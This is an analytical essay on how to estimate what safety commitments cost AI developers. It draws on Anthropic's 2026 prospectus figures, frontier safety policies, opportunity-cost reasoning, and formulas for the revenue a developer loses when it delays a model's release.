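# Estimating the commercial cost of keeping specific AI safety commitments

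## AI developers' safety commitments and how the developers earn and spend money

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, make safety commitments, which are public statements that they will or will not do a specified thing for the sake of safety. Some commitments take very little to keep. For example, publishing a promised safety document on launch day instead of three weeks later requires only some rushed work from a few employees. But a developer that holds back a finished model to keep a commitment loses sales, some of them to rivals, while still paying rent on its computers.

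The cost of a commitment is the developer's expected value if it breaks the commitment minus its expected value if it keeps it. Estimating it requires some knowledge of what developers have promised and how they earn and spend money.

### What developers have promised

Developers publish most of their safety commitments in frontier safety policies or frameworks, where "frontier" means the most capable current models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have joined since. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025.

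Most of the twelve work in roughly the same way. The developer names capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could help cause severe harm, for instance by giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. It tests its models against those thresholds and commits to stronger security and stronger safeguards against misuse when a model reaches one. If these aren't ready, it commits to halting either the model's release or its development.

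AI developers' safety commitments require seven different things. METR collected the wordings below from Magic, OpenAI and Meta in December 2025. Anthropic's wordings come from its Transparency Hub, a web page it last updated on July 23, 2026.

- Publish: Anthropic undertakes to issue a system card, a document on a model's abilities, limits and test results, with each new model family, and a report on the risks of its systems every three to six months.
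- Test: Magic, a developer of coding models, commits to building detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deploys frontier coding models.
- Secure: Anthropic keeps its models behind two-party controls, so that no employee can get at them alone, because anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) has the model.
- Reserve compute: OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people.
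- Restrict customers: Anthropic blocks some cybersecurity work on its models unless the customer applies for an exemption, and it gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners and some 40 further organisations that look after critical software.
- Delay: OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks.
- Pause: Meta will stop developing a model that reaches its "critical" threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk.

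The compute example differs from the others because it is three years old and was a standalone announcement. METR found nine elements common among the policies, and none of them sets aside computing power for safety. Of the seven examples, the Mythos Preview case is the closest to a developer holding back a finished model, although some organisations did get the model.

Commitments to publish, test and secure apply to nearly every model. Commitments to delay or pause apply only after a trigger, which is the event (usually a test result) that brings a conditional commitment into force. A developer can therefore keep a pause pledge for years without paying anything for it. But *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors on November 2, 2026 that it might be close to one of its triggers. The company's internal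 estimates indicated that AI might "imminently" speed up its research enough to meet a definition in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework.

METR found a commitment to secure model weights in eleven of the twelve policies. The more drastic commitments are somewhat rarer, with nine policies setting conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The count of eight may now be too high, because it includes Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its unilateral pledge to pause. Some policies also leave key judgments to the developer. OpenAI decides when it has "sufficiently minimized" a risk, and Meta decides whether it can mitigate one, so the same wording could delay a model by a week or a year.

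Some of these promises are also becoming law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Anthropic therefore now keeps two documents, a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and the Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and in places goes further. The state can penalize Anthropic for violating the compliance framework, while violating the voluntary policy would mainly reduce trust in the company.

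### How an AI developer makes and spends money

Nearly everything an AI developer does uses computing power (compute), which the developer usually buys as time on specialised chips in large data centres. Three activities compete for this compute.

Training is the process that produces a model. The developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through thousands of chips, and software adjusts the model's weights until it predicts and performs well. The developer pays for this before the model earns anything.

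Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Its cost grows with use because twice as many questions of the same length take about twice the chip time.

The third activity is capability research, in which a developer runs many smaller experiments to learn how to improve its next model. These experiments earn nothing now, but developers run them because a better model later attracts or retains customers. Safety testing and safety research use the same chips as all three activities.

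AI developers earn revenue in two main ways. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee to use a chatbot or a coding tool. Other customers, mostly businesses, connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API) and pay by the token, a word fragment that the model reads or writes. Anthropic earns far more from the second group. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts businesses' usage-based fees at $13.1bn of the company's $16.28bn revenue in the first half of 2026, or about 80%. Many of these customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering them cheaper tokens if they commit to a fixed minimum spend over several years. By June it had about $10.8bn of contracted revenue for services it had not yet delivered, less than its revenue in the second quarter alone.

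Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for an AI developer is largely inference. If each dollar of API revenue requires 40 cents of inference, the gross margin is 60%. Gross margin matters when estimating the cost of a safety commitment because lost revenue differs from lost profit. For each dollar of sales this developer loses when a customer leaves, it also frees 40 cents' worth of chip time for other uses.

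Anthropic uses a different ratio to guide its decisions, revenue per dollar of compute. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives compute spending of $5.6bn and revenue of $11.6bn for the second quarter of 2026, or a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar spent on compute. The spending figure covers all of the company's compute, including what it uses to build future models. Gross margin excludes that part, so these figures do not imply a gross margin of about 50%.

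### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, published detailed financial accounts for its share sale in November 2026. Before selling shares to the public, a US company files a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission on Form S-1. Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26 and added third-quarter results a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The quarterly figures below are unaudited and come from that amendment, as Rijo and Nolan (2026) report them in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

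| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $11.555bn | $16.956bn |
| Operating expenses | $10.6bn | $17.5bn |
| Operating profit or loss | $974m profit | $567m loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in three months, but the company went from a profit to a loss, for which it gives two main reasons. It spent $5.0bn, more than a quarter of its operating expenses, on compute under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than compute booked years ahead. It also recorded $2.0bn of non-cash charges for a programme that matches its employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, the quarter would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4bn. The adjusted margin in the table excludes both the donation charges and share-based pay, and Nolan notes that profit in dollars rose slightly on that basis.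 The $567m loss is therefore a weak guide to whether the business works. The fall in the adjusted margin is a better one, and expensive short-term compute accounts for most of that fall.

Competition also affected revenue, as price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its growth between the two quarters by about $600m.

The largest figure in the filing is the roughly $895.4bn that Anthropic has committed to future purchases and leases, substantially all of it for compute and infrastructure. These commitments are contracts to pay, not safety commitments. The total equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions another $150bn to $175bn of estimated compute payments that the total excludes.

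Buying this far ahead secures capacity that rivals also want, at a lower price than renting at short notice. It is also a bet on growth, because the agreements that Forlini describes run for one to twenty years and Anthropic owes much of the money even if its customers use little of the capacity. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup the spending, and thinks the company could struggle to pay if demand for its products is near saturation.

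Even so, Anthropic is not short of money today. It had $146.6bn in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale raised a record $81.3bn, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It can afford many safety measures, but the filing contains mixed evidence about whether it will choose to pay for them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in its case the responsible development of advanced AI. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing's first version, Mowshowitz finds that the company plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. Some of that is to be expected, since a prospectus is a sales document for investors.

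### Why most safety costs are opportunity costs

Suppose an AI developer wants to use a thousand chips for a week to test a new model for dangerous abilities. If it has already contracted for the chips, its bill is the same whether or not it runs the tests. But during the tests it can't use the chips for other work, such as serving paying customers or running experiments for the next model. Economists call the value of the best alternative given up an opportunity cost. Most of the cost of safety work to AI developers is opportunity cost, which their accounts don't list separately.

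The argument holds only if compute can be moved between tasks, since using a chip that could only run safety tests would displace no other work. Compute is largely movable. Anthropic spent years building software that assigns its workloads across several makes of chip (Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's) and across different cloud providers. When one team frees chip time, another can usually use it. A chip suited to inference may be a poor one for training, but a developer with this sort of software can find a use for most spare capacity.

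The same test can therefore cost little in one month and a lot in another, because it displaces sales when customers are waiting for compute but nothing of value when chips are idle. Anthropic's third quarter looks like a period when customers were waiting, since a company with plenty of spare compute wouldn't pay $5.0bn for expensive short-term capacity. In a quarter like that, the opportunity cost can become a cash expense, because a developer that uses chips for testing may rent replacements at short notice to avoid turning customers away. The rental price then sets a rough ceiling on the cost of testing, as long as there are chips to rent.

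Commitments that reduce sales affect a developer's finances differently, because revenue can fall much faster than costs. If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had been 1% lower with expenses unchanged, its operating loss would have been about $170m, or 30%, larger. In practice, Anthropic would have used the chips freed by the lost sales for other work, which would have offset part of the loss. The size of that offset depends on whether the developer has other valuable uses ready for the chips.

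Some safety costs are ordinary spending, such as salaries for people who write risk reports, fees for outside testers and equipment for guarding model weights. A pause in training, by contrast, can leave the developer paying for idle chips, because it can free more chips at once than the developer has other work for.

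## What counts as the cost of keeping a commitment

Written as a formula, the cost of a commitment is

C = V(break) − V(keep)

where V is the developer's expected discounted value. This is all the money the developer will take in from now on minus all the money it will pay out, with two adjustments. "Expected" means an average over the ways things could go, with likelier outcomes counting for more. "Discounted" means that later money counts for less, because a dollar in hand today can earn a return. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $110m that arrives in a year is worth $100m now. In symbols, with CF for each year's net cash and r for the discount rate:

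V = E[CF₀ + CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + …]

V(break) is the developer's value if it breaks the commitment, including the consequences, which may be earlier sales but also fines, angry customers and resignations. V(keep) is its value if it keeps the commitment. Both cases start on the same day with the same model, chips and staff. Rivals may behave differently in the two cases, and any difference affects C too.

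The formula compares keeping the promise with breaking it, not with never having made it. Suppose delaying a model would lose a developer $500m of profit, but releasing it on time would break a promise and drive away customers worth $200m. Keeping the promise then costs $300m. A developer that had promised nothing would give up the full $500m by waiting. C can also be negative, in which case the developer would lose money by breaking the promise and can keep it out of self-interest alone.

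### Expense, social cost and harm

C can be higher or lower than the accounting expense. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The cost is the model-building these people would otherwise have done, an opportunity cost that barely appears in the accounts. Conversely, the salary of a security engineer whom Anthropic would employ anyway is an expense but not part of C.

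C also differs from the cost to society. When a restriction leads a customer to switch from Anthropic to OpenAI, Anthropic loses the whole sale, while society loses only to the extent that OpenAI's product is worse for that customer. A delay can also cost society more than it costs the developer, because users often get more value from a model than they pay for. Anthropic's directors may weigh such effects when deciding whether to deploy an AI system, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. A board with that discretion can lawfully keep a commitment with a high C, but weighing the effects on society doesn't lower C.

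C also leaves out most of the harm that a breach might cause, because a developer can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose that breaking a commitment creates a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that does $10tn of damage. The expected harm is $10bn, but a developer worth $1tn can lose at most $1tn, so its own expected loss is at most $1bn. Insurance would not close that gap. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. C therefore measures how tempting a breach is but is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, which is why some would weight broken promises by harm instead.

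Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus to cover them. The same complaint would apply to using C to judge whether a commitment is worth having.

### Gross and net cost

Gross cost is what the developer loses by keeping a commitment. Net cost is the gross cost minus what the developer gains, such as trust, recruits or avoided penalties. C is the net cost. In the example of the delayed model, the gross cost is $500m and the net cost is $300m.

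A recent delay at Anthropic shows how hard it is to observe the difference between gross and net cost. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a claim about gross cost. According to Nolan, Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which might suggest that the net cost was negative.

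The share price is weak evidence for this. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also proposed new laws, and rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors may also have known about most of the delay already. Eleven days earlier, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) had described what appears to be the same delay, citing the company's prospectus. At most, the rise suggests that investors didn't consider a six-week delay disastrous.

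### One-off and recurring cost

The six-week delay is a one-off cost, though Anthropic may extend the delay. Reassigning staff is a recurring cost, because the first group will work on safety indefinitely and the company loses the other work they would have done each year.

An estimator compares the two kinds by converting the recurring cost into a present value. If a commitment costs *a* dollars a year for ever, and the cost grows at a rate *g*, its present value is *a*/(*r* − *g*), where *r* is the discount rate. At a 10% discount rate, a promise that costs $50m a year has a present value of $500m if the cost stays flat and $1bn if it grows by 5% a year. Testing and monitoring costs are likely to grow, because a developer with more models and more users has more to test and watch. A routine promise can therefore cost more than a delay that makes headlines. The formula works only when *g*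 is below *r*, so for a cost that grows faster the estimator has to pick an end date and add up the yearly costs.

### Expected cost and cost when due

Conditional commitments have two costs, one on the day of the promise and one on the day of the trigger. Suppose a developer promises to delay any model that fails a certain test. It puts the chance of a failure at 5% and the cost of the resulting delay at $2bn. The expected cost is 5% of $2bn, or $100m. If a model then fails, the cost when due is the full $2bn, twenty times as much. (Discounting lowers the first figure slightly. If the failure would come in two years, the expected cost at a 10% rate is about $83m.)

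A promise can therefore be profitable to make but very expensive to keep. If the promise in the example brings in $150m of business from reassured customers, making it is worthwhile, because the expected cost is only $100m. But by the time a model fails the test, the developer has already collected much of the $150m and will keep it either way. It then weighs the $2bn cost of keeping the promise against the trust it would lose by breaking it. A developer might also weaken the test, which lowers the 5% chance of failure, or withdraw the promise before any model fails.

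Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge early. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an essay by a software engineer, compares the dates with the company's valuations. Investors valued Anthropic at around $4bn when it made the pledge in 2023 and at $380bn when it dropped it. If a pause would have cost the same share of the company's value at both dates, the cost of a pause rose 95-fold, and the expected cost of the pledge rose with it even if a pause had become no more likely to be triggered. The engineer avoids claiming that the valuation caused the change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to *Time* by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

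### Hard cases

Some promises commit a developer to what it would do anyway. Anthropic would guard its model weights to some degree even without a promise, since a thief could sell its product. That part of the commitment costs zero or less, and only security beyond what the company would otherwise choose can add to C.

It is hard to know what the company would have done without the commitment. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. If so, the delay cost almost nothing. If Anthropic would have waited four weeks anyway, only the other two weeks count as a cost. Another commenter points to the staff moves as a further sacrifice, and those seem harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. Outsiders would need the company's original schedule to settle the question.

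When a law starts to require what a developer has already promised, C falls even though the work stays the same. Suppose writing and publishing a safety framework takes $3m of staff time. Leaving trust aside, C is $3m while the promise is voluntary. If the law then adds an expected penalty of $5m for failing to publish, V(break) drops by $5m and C becomes −$2m. The developer still spends the $3m, but keeping the promise is no longer evidence of restraint. Where a voluntary policy goes further than the law, C is the cost of the extra part minus the value of the trust the developer would lose by dropping it.

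Scarce compute can also make a commitment cheap to keep. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations for two months before it released Fable, a version with more safeguards. *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, a June 2026 Stratechery essay by the analyst Ben Thompson, describes an industry in which the supply of compute can't meet demand. A developer with no spare chips can serve a new model only by taking chips from an old one. If a chip earns $4 an hour with the old model and would earn $5 with the new one, holding back the new model costs $1 an hour, not $5. The cost is higher if customers leave for a rival with a better model. C is the same whether Anthropic held Mythos back out of caution or because it lacked chips, although the reason matters a lot when judging the company's sincerity.

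A restriction can also win customers. If it drives away buyers worth $80m and attracts cautious ones worth $100m, the gross cost is $80m and the net cost is −$20m. An estimator has to look for both groups, and the second is harder to find because new customers seldom give a single reason for signing up. There may also be a third group of customers, whom the restriction doesn't affect directly but who worry about its consequences. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, objecting in particular to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic now warns the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra contractual protections.

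### Safety as a selling point

Some people think that for Anthropic the net cost of most safety commitments is low or negative, because safety is part of what the company sells. Its founders have believed this from early on, and *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes their view that safety goes "hand in hand with profits and commercial success." Anthropic's business customers have reason to care whether a supplier is careful. The engineer who wrote the Tech Trenches essay had recommended Anthropic partly because of its pause pledge, and felt let down when the company dropped it.

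Recruitment may matter even more than sales. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has made offers to joined because of some responsible practice, and that "sometimes" the same happens with customers. Thompson goes further in the Stratechery essay. He thinks Anthropic sincerely believes in its safety mission, that the mission attracts researchers (many of them from OpenAI), and that the resulting policies keep turning out "to be great for business." One of his examples is a safeguard that made Fable worse at helping people build rival language models. Anthropic estimated it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The safeguard was invisible to users at launch, but after criticism Anthropic changed it so that Fable passes such requests to an older model and tells the user.

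Another of his examples has turned out less well. Anthropic began retaining all Fable usage data for 30 days, which it said was to prevent misuse. The policy covered even business customers to whom it had previously promised no retention. Thompson suspects that the company will eventually train on the data, although it has said it won't. Mowshowitz lists the data-retention issues among the reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter. Customers worried about misuse would welcome such a measure, but those careful about confidentiality may dislike it.

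Anthropic also warns investors that its stance on safety might bring political backlash or disproportionate regulation, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Amodei writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission, which can't be true if safety is always profitable. He has an obvious interest in making that claim, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with part of it, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has little choice.

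The selling-point argument is strongest for cheap commitments and weakest for a long pause. Suppose, generously, that a reputation for safety adds 5% to Anthropic's revenue. At the third quarter's rate, that is about $850m a quarter. A pause that cut revenue by 20% for one quarter would cost $3.4bn in sales, as much as the reputation adds in a year. No single commitment accounts for the whole reputation, so the gain from keeping one is only the revenue from customers who would leave if the company broke it.

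A longer pause would also eliminate the extra revenue from trust that was supposed to pay for it, since buyers won't pay more for a careful supplier whose models are two years old. Anthropic's founders seem to accept this. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Yet some researchers want a slowdown of that length. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably international agreement. Revenue from trust could plausibly cover much of the cost of a six-week delay, but I know of no evidence that it could cover a delay of years.

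### Double counting

The most common way to overstate C is to count the same loss twice under different names. Suppose a safety commitment delays the release of a finished model by six weeks. The developer has already rented the chips to serve the model and has no other use for them, and it never recovers the sales it misses.

| | Release on time | Release six weeks late | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
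| Revenue in the six weeks | $600m | $0 | $600m |
| Rent for the chips | $240m | $240m | $0 |
| Profit or loss | $360m profit | $240m loss | $600m |

The delay costs $600m, which is the lost revenue. Adding the $240m of idle hardware to get $840m would be wrong, because the developer pays that rent with or without the delay. The $600m can also be calculated as the lost profit ($360m) plus the idle hardware ($240m). If the developer finds other work worth $100m for the chips, the cost falls to $500m.

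Other losses can also be counted twice. The value of diverted compute already includes the revenue it would have earned, and a lead over rivals is valuable mainly because of the sales it brings. A fall in the share price is investors' estimate of all these losses, so an estimator can use it to check the total but shouldn't add it in.

Two commitments can also share one delay. Amodei gave both security and alignment (getting a model to behave as intended) as reasons for the six weeks. Suppose the security work needed four weeks and the alignment work six, and they ran in parallel. Adding the two times gives ten weeks of delay, when only six occurred. Breaking the security commitment alone would save no time, breaking the alignment commitment alone would save two weeks, and breaking both would save six. The estimator should first estimate the cost of keeping both commitments together, and any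 division of the six weeks between them is then partly arbitrary.

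## Revenue lost when a model's release is delayed

A developer that delays a new model keeps selling its old ones, so it loses only the new model's incremental revenue, meaning the revenue beyond what the existing models would have earned. Incremental revenue tends to be highest soon after launch and to fall as rivals and successors appear (revenue decay). Estimating the cost of a delay therefore requires knowing how much revenue a new model adds at launch and how quickly that amount decays. Developers publish neither number, but there is enough evidence to put rough limits on both.

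### Why a model earns most when it is new

A developer can charge a high price for a model that does something no other model can do. Within a few months a rival usually offers something similar, often for less, and the developer has to cut its price or lose customers. Soon afterwards the developer replaces the model with a better one. It has already paid to train the old model, and had only those few months of high prices to earn the money back.

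In June 2026, when the US government was restricting new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, applied this reasoning to delays. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Ball as writing that developers recoup a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competition reduces their margins. Ball warns that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window that labs have."

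There is good evidence for Ball's claim that the window is short. Ball's other claim, that the newest model brings in much of the money during that window, is less certain.

### What GPT-5 earned in four months

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of what a model earns at the frontier. Its March 2026 revision raised the estimate of inference costs and lowered the estimate of marketing costs, so earlier quotations differ from the figures given here.

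GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for about four months, from its release on August 7, 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it on December 11. Outsiders can't see what GPT-5 earned by itself, so Sevilla and colleagues estimated the revenue and costs of the "GPT-5 bundle", their name for everything OpenAI sold in those months, including older models such as GPT-4o.

The revenue estimate for GPT-5's four months is based on two reported figures. OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1bn in July 2025 and was about $1.7bn at the end of the year. Assuming steady exponential growth between the two, revenue averaged almost $1.5bn a month, or about $6bn in total. A reported gross margin of 33% on OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.1bn implies that the company spent $8.8bn on inference that year. The inference estimate for GPT-5's four months is a share of this, in proportion to revenue.

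| GPT-5 bundle, August to December 2025 | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | $6bn |
| Inference compute | $4bn |
| Staff, excluding research and development | $1bn |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5bn |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2bn |

Subtracting only the cost of inference leaves a gross profit of about $2bn, a margin of roughly 30%. Sevilla and colleagues tested how much their guesses mattered by recalculating the margin many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, and 90% of the results fell between 25% and 45%. With the other costs included, OpenAI roughly broke even before counting research and development and the roughly one-fifth of its revenue that it owed to Microsoft.

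The gross profit didn't cover the cost of developing GPT-5. OpenAI spent about $5bn on research and development between the release of its o3 model in April 2025 and GPT-5's launch in August. The study acknowledges that starting the count in April is somewhat arbitrary. Some earlier research also went into GPT-5, and some of the $5bn will benefit later models. Gross profit still falls short when GPT-5.2 is included, rising to about $4bn by early March 2026 while development costs rise to more than $7bn.

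Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly. Much of GPT-5's loss in value came from competition, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. This supports Ball's claim that developers have only a short window to recoup their costs, but it also suggests that Ball may overestimate how much they recoup in that time, at least for this model.

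If the date of GPT-5's replacement was fixed, releasing GPT-5 a month later would have cut the time before its replacement from four months to three. At the bundle's average monthly rate, OpenAI would have lost $1.5bn of revenue and $0.5bn of gross profit, but only if it would have sold nothing that month without GPT-5. The $5bn isn't part of the cost of a delay, because OpenAI had already spent it by the time GPT-5 was ready.

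### Why company revenue overstates the loss

Most ChatGPT subscribers would probably have kept paying for the older models for another month. Revenue from the ChatGPT bundle is therefore far higher than GPT-5's incremental revenue, and so is any company-wide total.

Data from Ramp, which processes payments for businesses, gives a better idea of what one model adds. Anthropic's Fable 5 was the best model on general sale when it came out in June 2026. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in July and 11.4% of what they spent on its models. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 23% of spending on OpenAI's models, about twice Fable 5's share.

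*Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) reproduces another breakdown of Ramp's July data, in which Fable 5 has 8% of spending and the older Opus 4.8 has 28%. The ten models listed account for only 63% of spending, so the lower figure for Fable 5 may simply reflect spending that Ramp couldn't assign to any model.

Anthropic's July revenue was $65bn annualised, or $5.4bn a month, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026), the *Financial Times* story behind Willison's post. If the Ramp shares hold for all of Anthropic's customers, Fable 5 brought in between $430m and $620m in July. Ramp thinks the true share is probably lower because its sample leans towards technology companies.

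Some of that money would have gone to Anthropic anyway. If every Fable 5 customer would otherwise have bought the same number of tokens from an Anthropic model at half the price, Fable 5's incremental revenue would be between $220m and $310m a month. Using Anthropic's full $5.4bn instead would overstate the loss from a delay by a factor of 9 to 25.

The estimate can also be biased in the other direction, because a flagship can attract customers who end up buying mostly cheaper models, and spending data can't link those sales to the flagship. I would guess this effect is smaller than the substitution effect for a delay of a few weeks, but it may matter more for a long delay.

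Fable 5 may also be unusual. It cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, according to Fortune (2026). Hammond reports that its slow uptake broke a pattern in which businesses defaulted to the most powerful model. Miles Clements, a partner at Accel, which has invested in Anthropic, told Hammond that this earlier period "was not a durable era." If he is right, delaying a flagship now costs a smaller share of revenue than it did a year or two ago. But businesses still use strong models. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, a later letter by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, finds that frontier models, including Anthropic's Opus line, still account for 45% of tokens, down from 53% in August.

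### How quickly the advantage fades

No developer has published how quickly a single model's incremental revenue declines. Price trends are indirect evidence of this, because a developer that launches late sells abilities that became cheaper during the delay.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Over those 23 months, the price halved about every seven months or faster. Revenue should fall more slowly than price, since customers buy more when tokens get cheaper. Part of the price drop came from more efficient inference, which also lowers the developer's costs.

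Prices were still falling in the summer of 2026. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes OpenAI cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and Anthropic launching Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. Opus 5 came out on July 24, about six weeks after Fable 5, and within a month businesses were spending more on it than on Fable 5. In this case, much of the harm to Fable 5's sales came from Anthropic's own cheaper model.

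The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz estimates that large improvements at the frontier arrive about every three and a half months. He also finds that the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many developers' models, offer about 77% of the frontier's performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price. OpenRouter's data excludes traffic sent directly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it probably understates demand for the best models.

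This evidence is consistent with a half-life of two, four or eight months for incremental revenue. The formulas below use four months and then vary it.

### Two formulas for the loss

Let r₀ be the new model's incremental revenue per month at launch, and let λ (lambda) be the rate at which it decays. After t months the model earns

r₀e^(−λt)

per month. A half-life of four months means that λ is 0.693/4, or about 0.173, so incremental revenue falls by about 16% each month. Let D be the length of the delay in months and T the time from the original launch date to the successor's launch, when the successor takes over the model's customers.

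The loss depends on what starts the decay. One possibility is calendar decay, in which a model's value falls from the original launch date whether or not the developer has released it. This happens when rivals improve and cut prices on their own schedules. A late model then misses its first D months of revenue and enters the market at the reduced level, so the loss is

r₀(1 − e^(−λD))/λ

The alternative is release decay, in which the fall begins only when the model goes on sale. Rivals might need access to the model before they can catch up, for example. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the downsides of late releases, points out that rivals can use a public model in their own research or train their models on its outputs. With release decay, a late model still starts at r₀. If its successor arrives on the original date, the late model misses its last D months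 instead of its first, and the loss is

r₀(e^(−λ(T−D)) − e^(−λT))/λ

A model that would add $1bn a month at launch, with a successor due after six months, would earn $3.73bn in incremental revenue over that period if released on time. With calendar decay, a one-month delay loses the model's best month, which costs (1 − 0.841)/0.173, or about $0.92bn (25% of the total). With release decay, the delay loses its worst month, which costs (0.420 − 0.354)/0.173, or about $0.39bn (10%).

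Part of the decay probably follows the calendar and part begins at release, because rivals make progress before a release and also learn from it. If each part accounts for half of the decay rate, the loss is about $0.66bn.

The relative difference between the two formulas shrinks as the delay grows. For a one-month delay, the calendar-decay loss is about 2.4 times the release-decay loss, and the two are equal at six months, when the model misses its whole life. Long delays do happen, as with Anthropic's Mythos. AI Futures Notes dates the model's first internal use to February 24, 2026, and Anthropic first sold a version, Fable 5, to the general public in June. If all three and a half months counted as delay, the cost would be 2.6 months of launch revenue with calendar decay and 1.7 months with release decay, though some of that time would have gone to ordinary preparation anyway.

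### When the successor is late too

Whether the next model is also delayed depends largely on what the developer is delaying. If a finished model is waiting for safety tests, the researchers can usually carry on with the next one, and they can use the unreleased model to help them. AI Futures Notes objects to release delays partly because this widens the gap between what a company has and what the public can see. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, by contrast, holds up the development of a model, so it could also delay the models after it.

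If release decay applies and the successor slips by the same month, the delayed model keeps its full six months on the market. It earns its $3.73bn one month late, which costs only about $30m at a discount rate of 10% a year. If the model after the successor arrives on schedule, the successor loses its last month, worth about $0.39bn. If instead every later model is also a month late and each earns as much as the first, the discounting losses add up to about $0.62bn, or one average month of incremental revenue.

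The table shows the loss from a one-month delay for different half-lives, again assuming launch revenue of $1bn a month and a new model every six months.

| Half-life | Calendar decay, successor on time | Release decay, successor on time | Release decay, all later models late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | $0.85bn | $0.15bn | $0.42bn |
| 4 months | $0.92bn | $0.39bn | $0.62bn |
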